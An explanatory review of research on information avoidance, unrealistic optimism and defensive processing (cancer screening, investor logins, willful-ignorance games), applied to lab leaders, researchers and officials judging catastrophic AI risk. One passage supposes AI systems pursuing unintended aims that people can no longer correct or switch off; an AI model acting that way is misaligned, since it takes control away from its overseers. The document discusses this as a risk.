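# Information avoidance and optimism bias among people deciding on frontier AI risk

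## What are information avoidance, unrealistic optimism and defensive processing?

Information avoidance, unrealistic optimism and defensive processing are three ways people stay less worried about a danger than the available evidence warrants. In information avoidance, a person chooses not to find out about the danger. In unrealistic optimism, a person knows the facts but still underestimates the risk. In defensive processing, a person understands a threatening message but then reduces its effect by finding fault with it or deciding that it applies to someone else. Psychologists and economists have studied these tendencies mostly in patients, investors and students. The consequences could be far larger among the much smaller group of company leaders, researchers and officials who make decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and must judge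 how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

A medical test shows how the three differ. Ireland's bowel-cancer screening programme invites people to collect a stool sample at home, which a laboratory checks for traces of blood. Suppose a man of 62 gets the invitation. He is avoiding information if he suspects what the test might show and puts the envelope in a drawer so as not to find out. He is unrealistically optimistic if he reads the leaflet, sees the risk for men of his age and, for no particular reason, puts his own at a tenth of that. Or suppose he takes the test, the laboratory finds blood, and a letter tells him to have a colonoscopy. He is processing the letter defensively if he understands it but tells himself that these tests are always going wrong, and that he will have the colonoscopy when work calms down.

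The failure can occur when a person seeks information, forms a belief from it, or responds to a threat they have understood. The stage matters in practice because a clearer leaflet doesn't help someone who never opens the envelope.

### Avoiding information

Health researchers commonly define information avoidance as behaviour "intended to prevent or delay the acquisition of available but potentially unwanted information", a wording that *Developing a framework for understanding health information behavior change* repeats. The word "intended" is important because people often fail to collect useful information, usually for mundane reasons rather than to avoid it.

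*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of the economic and psychological research, sets two criteria for "active" avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would turn it down even if it were free. The second criterion is harder to apply, because someone who skips an expensive test may be avoiding the price, the answer, or both, and may even use the price as an excuse to himself. The clearest evidence therefore comes from situations where the information is free or where people pay to stay ignorant.

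A survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake (2004), which Golman and colleagues describe, shows how much the criteria exclude. It covered more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, but only 23% of that group, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they had stayed away out of fear. The true share may be higher, because fear is hard to admit in a survey, but counting everyone who didn't return would overstate avoidance.

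Golman and colleagues use the term broadly, to include not paying attention to information one already has and interpreting it in a biased way. By their definition, the man who explains away his positive result is still avoiding information. The narrower sense covers only preventing or delaying the acquisition of information. Its advantage is that an observer can often check it, for example by finding out whether the man opened the envelope. It also fits the best-known example, the "ostrich effect", in which investors look at their portfolios less when the market is down. Neither sense implies that avoidance is always foolish, since an investor who doesn't look may be less likely to sell in a panic.

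### Optimism, and the standard for calling a belief biased

*What is unrealistic optimism?* (Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic, 2017) distinguishes two forms of unrealistic optimism. In absolute optimism, a person's estimate is more optimistic than an objective measure, such as an actuarial table or the eventual outcome. In comparative optimism, a person wrongly rates their own prospects as better than those of similar people. Someone can show one form without the other, like the woman in the paper's example who rates her chance of breast cancer below that of other women but above what a risk calculator would give. Hoping for a clear result is neither form, because hope involves no commitment about what is true. Jefferson and colleagues still treat most of the optimistic statements in this research as real beliefs, because people act on them, for instance by not buying health insurance.

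Unrealistic optimism is much easier to detect in a group than in an individual, and Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, treat the individual and group versions as separate types. Jefferson and colleagues observe that if 70% of people think they are less likely than average to divorce, they cannot all be right. But to identify which of them are wrong, one would need to know each person's objective risk.

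A belief can also turn out false without being biased, so researchers need a standard for how someone should have reasoned at the time. The usual standard is Bayesian updating, in which a person starts with how likely a claim was before the news came, then adjusts according to how much more likely that news would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The man with the test kit can serve again, with figures invented for easy arithmetic. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people like him have bowel cancer, and the test flags 8 of those 10 but also 50 of the 990 who are healthy. Before the test his chance of having cancer is 1%. A positive result puts him among 58 people of whom 8 have cancer, so his chance rises to about 14%. A negative one puts him among 942 people of whom 2 have it, and his chance falls to about 0.2%. Written in odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

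odds after the news = odds before × (chance of this news if he has cancer ÷ chance of this news if he does not)

The odds before a positive result are 10 to 990. Multiplying them by the ratio of 80% to about 5%, or roughly 16, gives odds of about 8 to 50 after the result.

The multiplication does not depend on how welcome the answer is. If he lowers his estimate to 0.2% after a clear result but raises it only to 3% after a positive one, he has broken the rule in the direction of comfort. Changing a belief more after good news than after equally informative bad news is called asymmetric updating. Steps of unequal size do not prove bias by themselves, because the news may not be equally informative. In this example, the correct response to bad news is a rise of 13 percentage points, and the correct response to good news is a fall of less than one. People also depart from the rule in ways that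 have less to do with comfort. In an experiment by Mobius and colleagues (2014), reported by Golman and colleagues, people learning about their own ability changed their beliefs more after good signals than after bad ones, but even after good signals they changed them less than Bayes' rule requires.

The rule does not set the starting estimate, so two people who start with different estimates can see the same evidence, update correctly, and still disagree.

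### Blunting a threat

Researchers classify defensive reactions in different ways. In *Defensive reactions to health-promoting information*, van 't Riet and Ruiter distinguish avoidance, denial, cognitive reappraisal (thinking about the threat differently so that it is less troubling) and suppression. Both their list and the questionnaires include avoidance, so the terms overlap. It is clearer to use "defensive processing" only for what people do once the message has reached them.

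For *The role of defensive information processing in population-based colorectal cancer screening uptake* (2023), Clarke, Hayes and colleagues gave a seven-part questionnaire on defensiveness to people whom the Irish screening programme had invited for testing. *Defensiveness may help explain limited uptake of FIT, Irish study finds* (2023), a news item from the American College of Physicians, gives sample statements. One part measures plain avoidance, with items about not watching television programmes on cancer. Other statements are closer to arguments, such as "Few people get bowel cancer", that one doesn't need screening because one's bowels are regular, or that one will take the test when life is less busy. After adjustment for social and demographic differences, people who scored higher on any part were less likely to have taken the test. After further adjustment for behavioural factors,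 two forms of defensiveness still predicted not taking it, namely denying that the test was urgent and exempting oneself.

This result is tentative for two reasons. The researchers sent the survey to 3,738 people who had taken the test and 3,738 who had declined it, and received replies from 1,988 (53%) of those who had taken it and 311 (8%) of those who had declined. People who throw away screening letters probably also throw away questionnaires about them, so the survey may have missed the most avoidant people. The survey also asked people for their reasons after they had taken or declined the test, so some of those reasons could be later justifications.

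### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose the man with the positive result never has his colonoscopy. His doctor sees only the missed appointment, which could have at least four different explanations. He may hold a biased belief, having convinced himself that the result means nothing. His belief may be accurate but overridden by his incentives, because he cannot afford a week without wages. He may be telling his family that he is fine while lying awake worrying, so that what he says differs from what he thinks. Or he may honestly, and perhaps correctly, disagree with his doctor because a colonoscopy two years ago found nothing.

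The same four readings are possible when the head of a lab (a company that develops frontier AI) calls the risk of catastrophe small and releases a new system. The executive may have discounted evidence of danger. The executive may think the risk is serious but expect a rival to release a similar system anyway, or stand to make a fortune. The executive may be trying to reassure investors. Or the executive may have examined the evidence carefully and estimated a lower risk than critics did. The same readings apply to someone who warns of human extinction, since alarm can also come from bias, attract funding or serve an audience.

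Outsiders rarely have the evidence to tell whether someone is biased, insincere or responding to incentives. Private messages could reveal a gap between what a person says and what they believe. If their conduct changed when their incentives did, without any new facts, that would point to incentives. To show bias, one could compare how the person treats reassuring and worrying test results of equal quality. The distinction also affects which remedies could work. For example, a course in probability will not help someone who already judges the probabilities correctly but has a strong reason to ignore them.

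The categories overlap, because incentives can change what people sincerely believe. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which negotiators read the materials of a legal case and predicted the judge's ruling. Those who learned before reading whether they would act for the plaintiff or the defendant made far more one-sided predictions than those who learned it afterwards, and reached a costly deadlock more often. All of them were paid for accuracy and so had good reason to predict honestly, but knowing their side in advance biased how the first group read the materials.

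### Catastrophic AI risk and the lack of feedback

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some scenarios involve misuse, such as a group using AI to help make a pathogen. In others, AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Lab leaders decide whether to train and release a system. Researchers design the safety tests and interpret the results, and policymakers decide what the law will require.

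None of these people gets much feedback on the judgement that matters most. A screening programme can compare its forecasts with the number of cancers found among thousands of people, but there has been no human extinction to compare forecasts with. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave this as one reason why he expected people to underestimate the chance of extinction. He drew on research showing that people on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people take fewer precautions, and average yearly damage goes up.

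A run of good outcomes can be just as misleading. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses $10.20 on average, but more than a third of people who made the investment fifty times would never see a loss.

This makes the absolute standard for optimism very hard to apply. No actuarial table exists for checking a lab leader's estimate of extinction risk, and by the time an outcome could settle the question, it would be too late. An observer can, however, examine how that leader handles evidence in the meantime.

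### From general bias research to AI

Yudkowsky's chapter applied decades of laboratory findings on judgement to global catastrophic risks, including AI. Most of the errors he covered have no motive behind them, such as anchoring on irrelevant numbers or judging an event's frequency by how easily examples come to mind. The chapter has no section on information avoidance, and the closest topic is motivated scepticism, in which people ask whether the evidence *allows* a conclusion they like but whether it *compels* one they dislike. Yudkowsky suggested that the prospect of extinction might make people search frantically for arguments that it won't happen, but not search as hard for reasons why it would. This was conjecture, and he acknowledged that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk.

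He used himself as an example. He had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, a statement he later called "complete gibberish". He had also expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and at first it caused him no anxiety.

The chapter ends with a warning that anyone who knows a list of biases can find one in any uncomfortable argument, so a critic should demonstrate a factual error first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" Proving that lab leaders have a motive for optimism, or that some of their critics are prone to gloom, would not show whether AI is dangerous.

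Seventeen years later, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, set out to extend Yudkowsky's work to AI developers, safety researchers, policymakers and the public. They started with existing lists of biases, chose those that seemed relevant to keeping AI in line with human intentions, and dropped the ones for which the evidence was less convincing or they could not think of a meaningful example, which left about twenty. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses about which biases could plausibly affect decisions about AI, but it doesn't measure whether they do. The review contains no data on the judgements of AI decision-makers, and its claims about them are mostly about what "might" or "could" happen.

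Roy-Stang and Davies offer little on the biases closest to this subject. In their entry on the ostrich effect, they suggest that developers might ignore signs that a project is less safe than they expected, and they recommend regular feedback on progress. They call for field research inside AI companies and government agencies on which remedies work there. They decline to draw a general conclusion about optimism and pessimism because they found that both vary widely between individuals and have many influences.

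## How often do people avoid useful information that may be bad?

Most measurements of information avoidance come from studies of investors checking their savings and patients deciding whether to take medical tests. The investor studies use login records rather than self-reports. The medical studies involve far more serious news, but many rely on what people say they would do.

### Investors and the ostrich effect

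A saver who hears that the stock market fell can guess that her own savings fell too, but she has to log in to see by how much. Logging in is free and takes a minute. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) predicted that if people dislike having bad news confirmed, they will log in less when the market is down. They tested this with daily login totals from the Swedish state pension system (2002 to 2004) and Vanguard, a large American fund company (2006 to mid-2008). On days when the market index was one percentage point higher relative to its average over the previous four days, Swedish savers looked at their accounts about 1% more and Vanguard's clients logged in 5–6% more.

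People might also log in more in rising markets because they want to trade. The Swedish records included the number of trades, so Karlsson and colleagues could separate looking from trading. Look-ups still correlated with the market index when trades were held constant (0.35), but trades hardly correlated with it when look-ups were held constant (0.04). The researchers could not as easily rule out that newspapers write more about rising markets and so remind people to look, though they knew of no evidence for this. We also can't tell from daily totals whether the people who log in after a rise are the ones who stay away after a fall.

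*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) tracked how often individual savers logged in to their retirement accounts, using Vanguard's records of 1,168,309 people from 2007 and 2008. Most of the analysis used a random sample of 100,000 people who received no paper statements, since a statement in the post would deliver the bad news anyway. Logins were 9.5% lower after a day on which the Dow Jones index of American shares had fallen. Savers also logged in less when investors expected large market swings in either direction. Each extra front-page story about the stock market was associated with about 4% more logins, but the drop after a fall remained when the researchers accounted for news coverage.

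Trading explains little of this pattern. Over the two years, the median saver logged in on 36 days and traded on one. People who looked on a Saturday were more likely to look again on Sunday if the market had done well that week, although no price had changed in between. The pattern reversed among savers who owned no shares, for whom a rising stock market is not good news. Of those savers with a statistically clear pattern, 67% logged in more after the market fell.

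A drop of 9.5% is not large, since about 90 logins still happen after a bad day for every 100 after a good one. When Sicherman and colleagues estimated the pattern for each saver separately, only 14% had a clear one. Of those, 79% were ostriches, who log in less after bad days, so about 11% of the sample were identifiable ostriches. The true share could be higher, because many people logged in too rarely for any pattern to show. It could also be a little lower, because with a 5% threshold for significance, roughly 5,000 of the 100,000 accounts would pass by luck, about half in each direction. Luck could therefore account for most of the 2,900 savers who seemed to do the opposite, and for some of the ostriches.

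### Why some investors look more after losses

In *The Meerkat Effect*, Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014) studied 617 British clients of Barclays Wealth Management from 2004 to 2009. These investors logged in more on days when the market rose or fell. They even logged in more at weekends, when the market was closed, if it had moved sharply in either direction on the Friday. The researchers had expected to find ostriches, investors who look less when the market falls, and to link their behaviour to anxiety. They instead compared the clients to meerkats, which stand up and look around when something happens.

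The ostrich and meerkat results conflict less than their names suggest. Compared with a flat day, the main model in the British study implies about 6% more logins when the market rises by 1% and about 2% more when it falls by 1%, so these investors also looked more when the news was good than when it was bad. Duane Seppi, one of the researchers behind the original ostrich study, suggested to Gherzi and colleagues that a general urge to look when markets move could be hiding an ostrich effect. This fits another of their results: clients looked less after losses when the analysis left out logins that led to a trade and measured the market over five days.

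Sicherman and colleagues found that, compared with a flat day, American investors logged in to their accounts less after the stock market fell by up to about 3% in a day, but more after larger falls. Most of those larger falls came in the financial crisis of late 2008, so the finding about them rests on a small number of extreme days.

The samples also differed. Barclays invited only clients who traded more than once a year, and 617 of the 19,251 invited completed the required survey. The respondents were 93% men, with an average income above £76,000. They logged in on 37% of trading days, whereas about 2% of Vanguard's clients logged in on a typical day. Frequent traders have more use for bad news and less chance of staying ignorant of it for long. Timing may also matter, since the British study compared logins with the market's movement on the same day, while the American study used the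 previous day's movement.

Nationality is a less likely explanation. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) examined about 97,000 accounts at Barclays' British share-dealing service from 2012 to 2016 and found that investors looked at their accounts less often when a share they had recently bought was losing money.

### Looking away from what one already knows

That study followed investors for five trading days after they had bought a share and made no other trade. If the share had risen the day before, investors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in, an increase of 8.2%. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the market index and the investor's other holdings. An investor can only react to a gain he already knows about, so he learns little or nothing new by logging in. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues call the pleasure or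 pain of dwelling on something one already knows "attention utility".

The researchers could not rule out other explanations from login records alone, so they also ran experiments. They asked investors to name a share they owned, emailed them its recent performance, and then offered to pay them for completing a survey about it. People whose share had gained were 20.8% more likely to take the survey. In a second experiment, doubling the payment raised participation less than owning a share that had gained did. In a third, promising some people new information about their share if they took part made little difference.

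In the narrow sense, this is not information avoidance, because there is nothing left to find out. Some of the missing logins in the earlier studies may also have come from people who roughly knew their losses and did not want to look at them. The consequences can still be much the same. Investors with a loss on one share also traded less of everything else, and the drop in logins accounted for nearly all of that reduction.

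Bank customers behave similarly. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2018) used records from Icelandic software that shows people all their accounts in one place. They compared each user with that user's own past, so differences between rich and poor users could not explain the result. People were 62% more likely than usual to log in on payday. They logged in more when they had more cash, and logins jumped when a current account went from negative to positive. Logins also rose on the day a credit card bill was due, but only about half as much as on payday.

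In a companion study, Olafsson, Pagel and their co-authors estimated that each extra login saved these people about $2.50 in overdraft fees. It is less clear whether people look even less when they are deep in debt. The 2018 version of the main paper reported that people with their largest overdrafts looked somewhat more than people with medium-sized ones, while the version published in 2025 reports that attention keeps falling as the debt grows. Part of the pattern may also come from people checking their accounts elsewhere. The software cannot move money, so an overdrawn user may go straight to the bank's website to fix the problem, and the software's login records would miss that visit.

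### Medical tests

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest estimate for medical information. It combined 92 studies and six American survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. Overall, 30% of people avoided medical information or were likely to (95% confidence interval 26.5% to 34.1%). The estimates for individual diseases were much less precise.

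| Disease | Estimated share avoiding | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the diseases could easily be wrong, and the Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies with 251 participants in total. The order is consistent with people avoiding news most when they can do least about it, since diabetes is manageable and the last two diseases are incurable. A single American study of HIV testing supplied 366,280 of the half a million people, so the total is less impressive than it sounds.

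A bigger difficulty is that Offer and colleagues counted people as avoiding information if they refused a test, put off seeing a doctor, never came back for a result, or said they would rather not know. Some of these people had reasons other than not wanting to know, as did most of those in the survey by Sullivan and colleagues who never collected their HIV result. The 30% is therefore closer to the share of people who go without the information, or expect to, than to the share who deliberately avoid it.

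The underlying studies have other weaknesses. Most (87%) were observational, and 82% did not use random samples. Only 3% were preregistered. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards.

The strongest predictor of avoidance was expecting stigma from a bad result, with a correlation of 0.36, although only three studies measured it. People also avoided information more if they felt overloaded with it (0.26), and less if they felt able to manage their own health (−0.28) or trusted the medical system (−0.25). Gender made no difference. These correlations are modest, since even 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation between people, and they don't establish causation.

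On average, the perceived threat of the disease was also unrelated to whether people were willing to find out, with a correlation of 0.00. But the correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.42 to 0.28. In some groups, people who saw the disease as more threatening were more willing to find out, and in others they were less willing.

An experiment on herpes, which the community website Gay Sonoma describes in an article on delayed HIV testing, gives clearer evidence of why people avoid information. Ganguly and Tasoff offered college students a test for the virus, and some gave up $10 to avoid the result. Cost and inconvenience cannot explain that choice. Students were about three times as likely to refuse the test for the type 2 virus, which people fear more, as the test for type 1. So dread increased avoidance here, at least between two versions of a similar disease. Most students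 still accepted both tests.

The stakes are far higher with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. A genetic test can detect it years before symptoms appear. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) followed people at risk and found that few took the test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it decided differently. Even without a cure, the result would have been useful because it would have changed how people planned their lives.

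Such low uptake seems inconsistent with the pooled estimate that 40% avoid information about Huntington's, which would leave a majority willing to know. One likely reason is that people find it easier to agree to a test in a questionnaire than to take it. If so, surveys of intentions understate avoidance for the most frightening diseases, while counts of missed appointments overstate it for others.

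### Is avoidance a stable trait?

*Measuring Information Preferences* (Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2021) introduces a questionnaire that measures how much people want useful information that may be unpleasant. The questionnaire describes situations in which a person could learn something about their health, their money or how others see them, and asks how much they would want to know. In one, a doctor can estimate how long the person is likely to live. Across three studies with more than 2,300 people, the scores predicted real choices to receive or refuse information, including choices on subjects the questionnaire did not cover. A person's answers were fairly stable over time but could differ between subjects. For example, someone keen to see a medical result might prefer not to know how a past investment had turned out.

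The investor records are consistent with information avoidance being a weak trait. Sicherman and colleagues measured each saver's tendency to avoid looking at their account in 2007 and again in 2008, and the correlation between the two years was 0.39. It was only 0.17 when they compared the savers' rank order, which gives less weight to extreme cases. Avoidance in one year therefore only weakly predicts avoidance in the next, even for the same account and the same kind of news. It would be a worse predictor for a different kind of news, so whether the head of an AI lab opens letters from the hospital is a poor guide to whether that person reads an alarming safety report.

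### When people look at bad news

There is no single rate of avoidance, because the studies measure different things. In the investor studies, people usually look about a tenth less often when the news may be bad. In the medical studies, usually between a quarter and two-fifths of people go without the information. Looking is more common than avoidance on both measures, but avoidance is common enough to matter wherever a decision depends on one person's willingness to look.

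People seem more willing to look when they can act on what they find. Sicherman and colleagues and Gherzi and colleagues both found that people who logged in after a fall were more likely to trade than those who logged in after a rise. In a laboratory trading game by Brown and Kagel (2009), which Gherzi and colleagues describe, each player held one of twenty shares and could check how the other shares had done, which might have shown that they had chosen badly. Most players with a falling share chose to look, while most with a rising share did not.

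Waiting can also be worse than knowing. In an experiment by Berns and colleagues (2006), people who were about to receive an electric shock chose a stronger one if it meant a shorter wait. Anxiety does not always lead to avoidance. When the market fell, more neurotic Barclays clients increased their logins more steeply than calmer clients did. Gherzi and colleagues suggest that people who invest over short periods want to get bad news over with, whereas people saving for a distant retirement can put it off.

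## Why would anyone refuse free and useful information?

Standard economic theory has trouble explaining why students would give up $10 to avoid a herpes test result. In that theory, information is worth however much it improves a person's decisions. If it doesn't improve them, the person can ignore it, so nobody should turn down free information unless ignorance gives them an advantage. Golman and colleagues divide the explanations into hedonic ones, in which knowing would feel bad, and strategic ones, in which knowing would change what the person or someone else does next.

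### Beliefs that hurt

Belief-based utility is the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from what the belief helps a person do. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to include what people feel while they wait for an uncertain outcome. People in their model still try to do as well as possible, but they take into account the worry before an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

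An example with invented numbers shows how this can make a free test unattractive. A woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a test would bring bad news. If the news is bad, acting early would save her 10 units of whatever she values, and she can't act without the test. Her dread depends on q, the probability she puts on the bad news:

v(q) = −20q²

Her dread is now −20 × 0.04, or −0.8, because q is 0.2. If she takes the test, there is a 20% chance that q rises to 1 and her dread goes to −20, and an 80% chance that both go to zero. That averages −4, so the test adds 3.2 of dread on average. Its benefit is only 0.2 × 10, or 2, so she declines. If early action saved 20 instead of 10, the benefit would be 4 and she would take the test. The break-even point is a saving of 16.

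The squared term puts her off the test because it gives her, at a 20% suspicion, only 4% of the dread she would feel if she were certain. If her dread rose in proportion to the probability (−20q), it would be −4 before the test and −4 on average afterwards, and she would take any free test that was even slightly useful. People whose suspicions hurt more than in proportion to the probability, like those who chose a stronger electric shock over a longer wait, would want to know even if they could do nothing about it.

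Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, worked out a medical version. A patient can learn her diagnosis for free and then choose a treatment, and how she feels today depends on the health she expects later. She refuses the diagnosis when

u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s − l(s, t\*)])

Here s is the best health that her diagnosis allows, E is an average over the possible diagnoses, and u is how she feels about the health she expects. The treatment she would choose without a diagnosis is t\*, and l is the health she loses if that treatment is wrong for her. The left side is the average emotional harm of finding out. It is positive only if a drop in expected health hurts her more than an equal rise pleases her. The right side is what she gains from getting the right treatment.

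In the model, a patient always finds out her diagnosis if doctors can fully cure every condition she might have, because no diagnosis is then bad news. She also never avoids the doctor over small problems if the visit is useful. Anxiety keeps her away only when the news could be very bad, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would make her more likely to go as her symptoms got more serious. The model can't explain why people neglect sunscreen or hard hats, because those precautions work without anyone learning anything.

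Kőszegi's patient interprets everything she learns correctly and controls only how much she learns. In Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), people instead hold the beliefs that make them happiest on average, after accounting for the harm from worse decisions. A little optimism nearly always makes them better off, because the pleasure grows in proportion to the bias while the harm at first grows with its square. Someone who is slightly too hopeful about her pension saves slightly too little, but a small error near the best amount makes hardly any difference. Doubling the bias doubles her pleasure and makes the loss about four times as large, which is still tiny. Information can then be unwelcome because it makes the optimism harder to maintain. Golman and colleagues explain the low uptake of Huntington's testing this way.

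Only the optimist herself loses so little, because her choice was close to the best one for her own interests. She was not maximising other people's interests, so even a small error can harm them in proportion to its size.

### Does control make people look?

These models predict that people avoid information less when they can do more about what they learn. In a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi (2004), which Golman and colleagues describe, 33–47% of people were willing to take a test for an untreatable condition and 80–93% for a treatable one. The test's accuracy and the condition's prevalence made no difference. The ranking of diseases in the pooled medical data also weakly supports the prediction.

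Standard theory makes this prediction too, since a treatment makes the test more useful. Better evidence for belief-based utility comes from people who pay not to know. In another experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, Eil and Rao (2011) gave participants an IQ test or had others rate their looks, then showed them part of the result. Participants who were disappointed by the partial result were less likely to want the rest, and some paid to avoid it.

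That experiment also shows a weakness in the worked example. The extra dread from looking is 20q(1 − q), so the woman looks if early action saves more than 20(1 − q). That threshold is 16 at a 20% chance of bad news and 4 at an 80% chance, so she should be more willing to look when bad news is more likely. People often do the reverse. Kőszegi cites a finding that women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing.

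One possible reason is that confirmed bad news is harder to stop thinking about than a suspicion. Falk and Zimmermann (2016), again according to Golman and colleagues, found that people were more inclined to avoid learning whether they would receive electric shocks if they had a quiz to distract them. Any explanation based on dread also has to account for curiosity, because people in other experiments paid for information that could not affect their decision.

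People may also be wrong about how they will feel. Smith and colleagues (2009) followed patients after bowel operations that left them with a colostomy or ileostomy. Patients for whom this was permanent grew happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population. Those who might later have it reversed started slightly happier but became steadily more miserable. These patients weren't avoiding information, but the study suggests that staying ignorant to protect one's peace of mind may reduce it.

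### Willful ignorance and the moral wiggle room game

A patient who skips a test mostly harms herself. Willful ignorance is avoiding information about how one's actions affect others, which leaves room to act selfishly. The standard experiment comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One participant, the chooser, picks option A or option B, and the choice decides what both she and a partner are paid. There are two possible sets of payments, each equally likely:

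| | Interests conflict | Interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Chooser $6, partner $1 | Chooser $6, partner $5 |
| Option B | Chooser $5, partner $5 | Chooser $5, partner $1 |

In the baseline version, the chooser knows she is in the left-hand column and being generous will cost her a dollar. In the hidden version, she sees only her own payments. She can click a button to find out which column applies, at no cost and without anyone knowing, or choose straight away.

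Someone who wanted her partner to do well would click, and someone who didn't care would take the $6 in either version. But 44% of choosers in the hidden version never clicked, and people were significantly less generous than in the baseline. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. If they don't know that the $6 hurts anyone, they can take it and still think well of themselves.

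*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of this experiment. On average, 40% avoided the information, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people received it automatically. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) obtained avoidance rates for 14 of the published articles that used this game, and these ranged from 16% to 73%. Some later studies, including ones with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

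Small changes in the set-up can greatly affect how many people stay ignorant. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when the computer revealed the payments unless they objected. The effort of clicking probably doesn't explain the ignorance alone, because people readily clicked when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse for a selfish choice. In work by Grossman and van der Weele, which Golman and colleagues summarise, more people looked at the hidden payments after deciding than before, when the answer could still have obliged them to give up a dollar.

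### How much of it is excuse-seeking?

Vu and colleagues consider their results consistent with people looking for excuses. One argument for that view is that people who stay ignorant are more likely to choose the selfish option. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, point out that this is weak evidence. If the chooser doesn't click, her partner gets $3 on average from either option, while she gets $6 from one and $5 from the other. She has no reason to take the $5, whether she stayed ignorant out of selfishness or inattention.

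To separate the motives, tho Pesch and colleagues had 878 people make a series of decisions over ten days. In one version, people divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities, so they had nothing to gain from an excuse but still had to choose between a fair split and a larger total. A third version also involved two charities, but one option was plainly better, so there was no dilemma. The share who stayed ignorant was 22.5% when their own money was at stake, 20.4% when they had to weigh one charity against another, and 13.5% when one option was plainly better.

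The researchers then looked at who had stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake. About 33% of the decisions to ignore the information came from people who ignored it in every version, which suggests inattention. Another 19% came from people who ignored it only when there was a difficult trade-off, whether or not their own money was involved. People who ignored it only when they stood to gain made 41% of the decisions. Just over half of those, or about 21% of the total, fit excuse-seeking fully, because they came from people who had also been generous when they could see the payments and selfish when they could not.

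This figure is rough, because Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of choice rather than measuring them directly. A person who wants an excuse when her own money is involved might also be careless with money for charities, and they would have classified her as inattentive. The participants were also more generous and less avoidant than those in the original experiment. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who doesn't look is avoiding something they don't want to know.

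### When knowing creates a duty

Ignorance can also be useful. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who avoids asking members whether they would accept the employer's first offer. If they would, he is better off not knowing, because he can then hold out for more without bluffing. People use the same tactic on themselves. In an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner (2015), participants did a tedious task for either €1 or €0.10 per item, and 32% chose not to find out their rate. Those who chose not to know worked as hard as people who knew they were on the high rate, and harder than people who knew they were on the low one.

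Legal rules can reward this kind of strategic ignorance. Golman and colleagues note that the law often holds people criminally responsible for negligence only if they knew of a danger to life or safety, or could reasonably be expected to know. Someone who ignores an obvious hazard can therefore still be liable, but people have an incentive not to investigate an uncertain danger that nobody else has noticed. Similarly, a taxpayer who sincerely believes a doubtful deduction is valid has a reason not to ask an accountant.

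Organisations can avoid information without anyone deciding to hide anything. Rayner (2012), whom Golman and colleagues cite, described a programme to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay, in the eastern United States. Its managers judged progress with a computer model, which showed the water getting cleaner. Water samples showed no discernible change, but little attention or money went to the field measurements that could have confirmed that the programme wasn't working.

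O'Brien, Foust and Taber (2024), in *Physical health mindsets and information avoidance*, directly tested whether an obligation to act makes people less willing to learn their risk. They offered 735 American adults a free online calculator that estimates the risk of prediabetes, which is raised blood sugar that people can often reverse through exercise and other changes. Beforehand, they told half the participants that anyone at high risk should make an appointment with a doctor for further tests. They told the other half only to expect information about what to do next.

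People who read about the appointment were more likely to refuse the calculator (odds ratio 1.42, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.90). Since 43% of all participants refused, that means roughly 47% in this group and 39% in the other. But when O'Brien and colleagues asked how interested people were in learning their risk, the two groups gave much the same answers. Their stated interest didn't reflect the effect that the prospect of a duty had on their behavior, which is another reason to distrust surveys of intentions.

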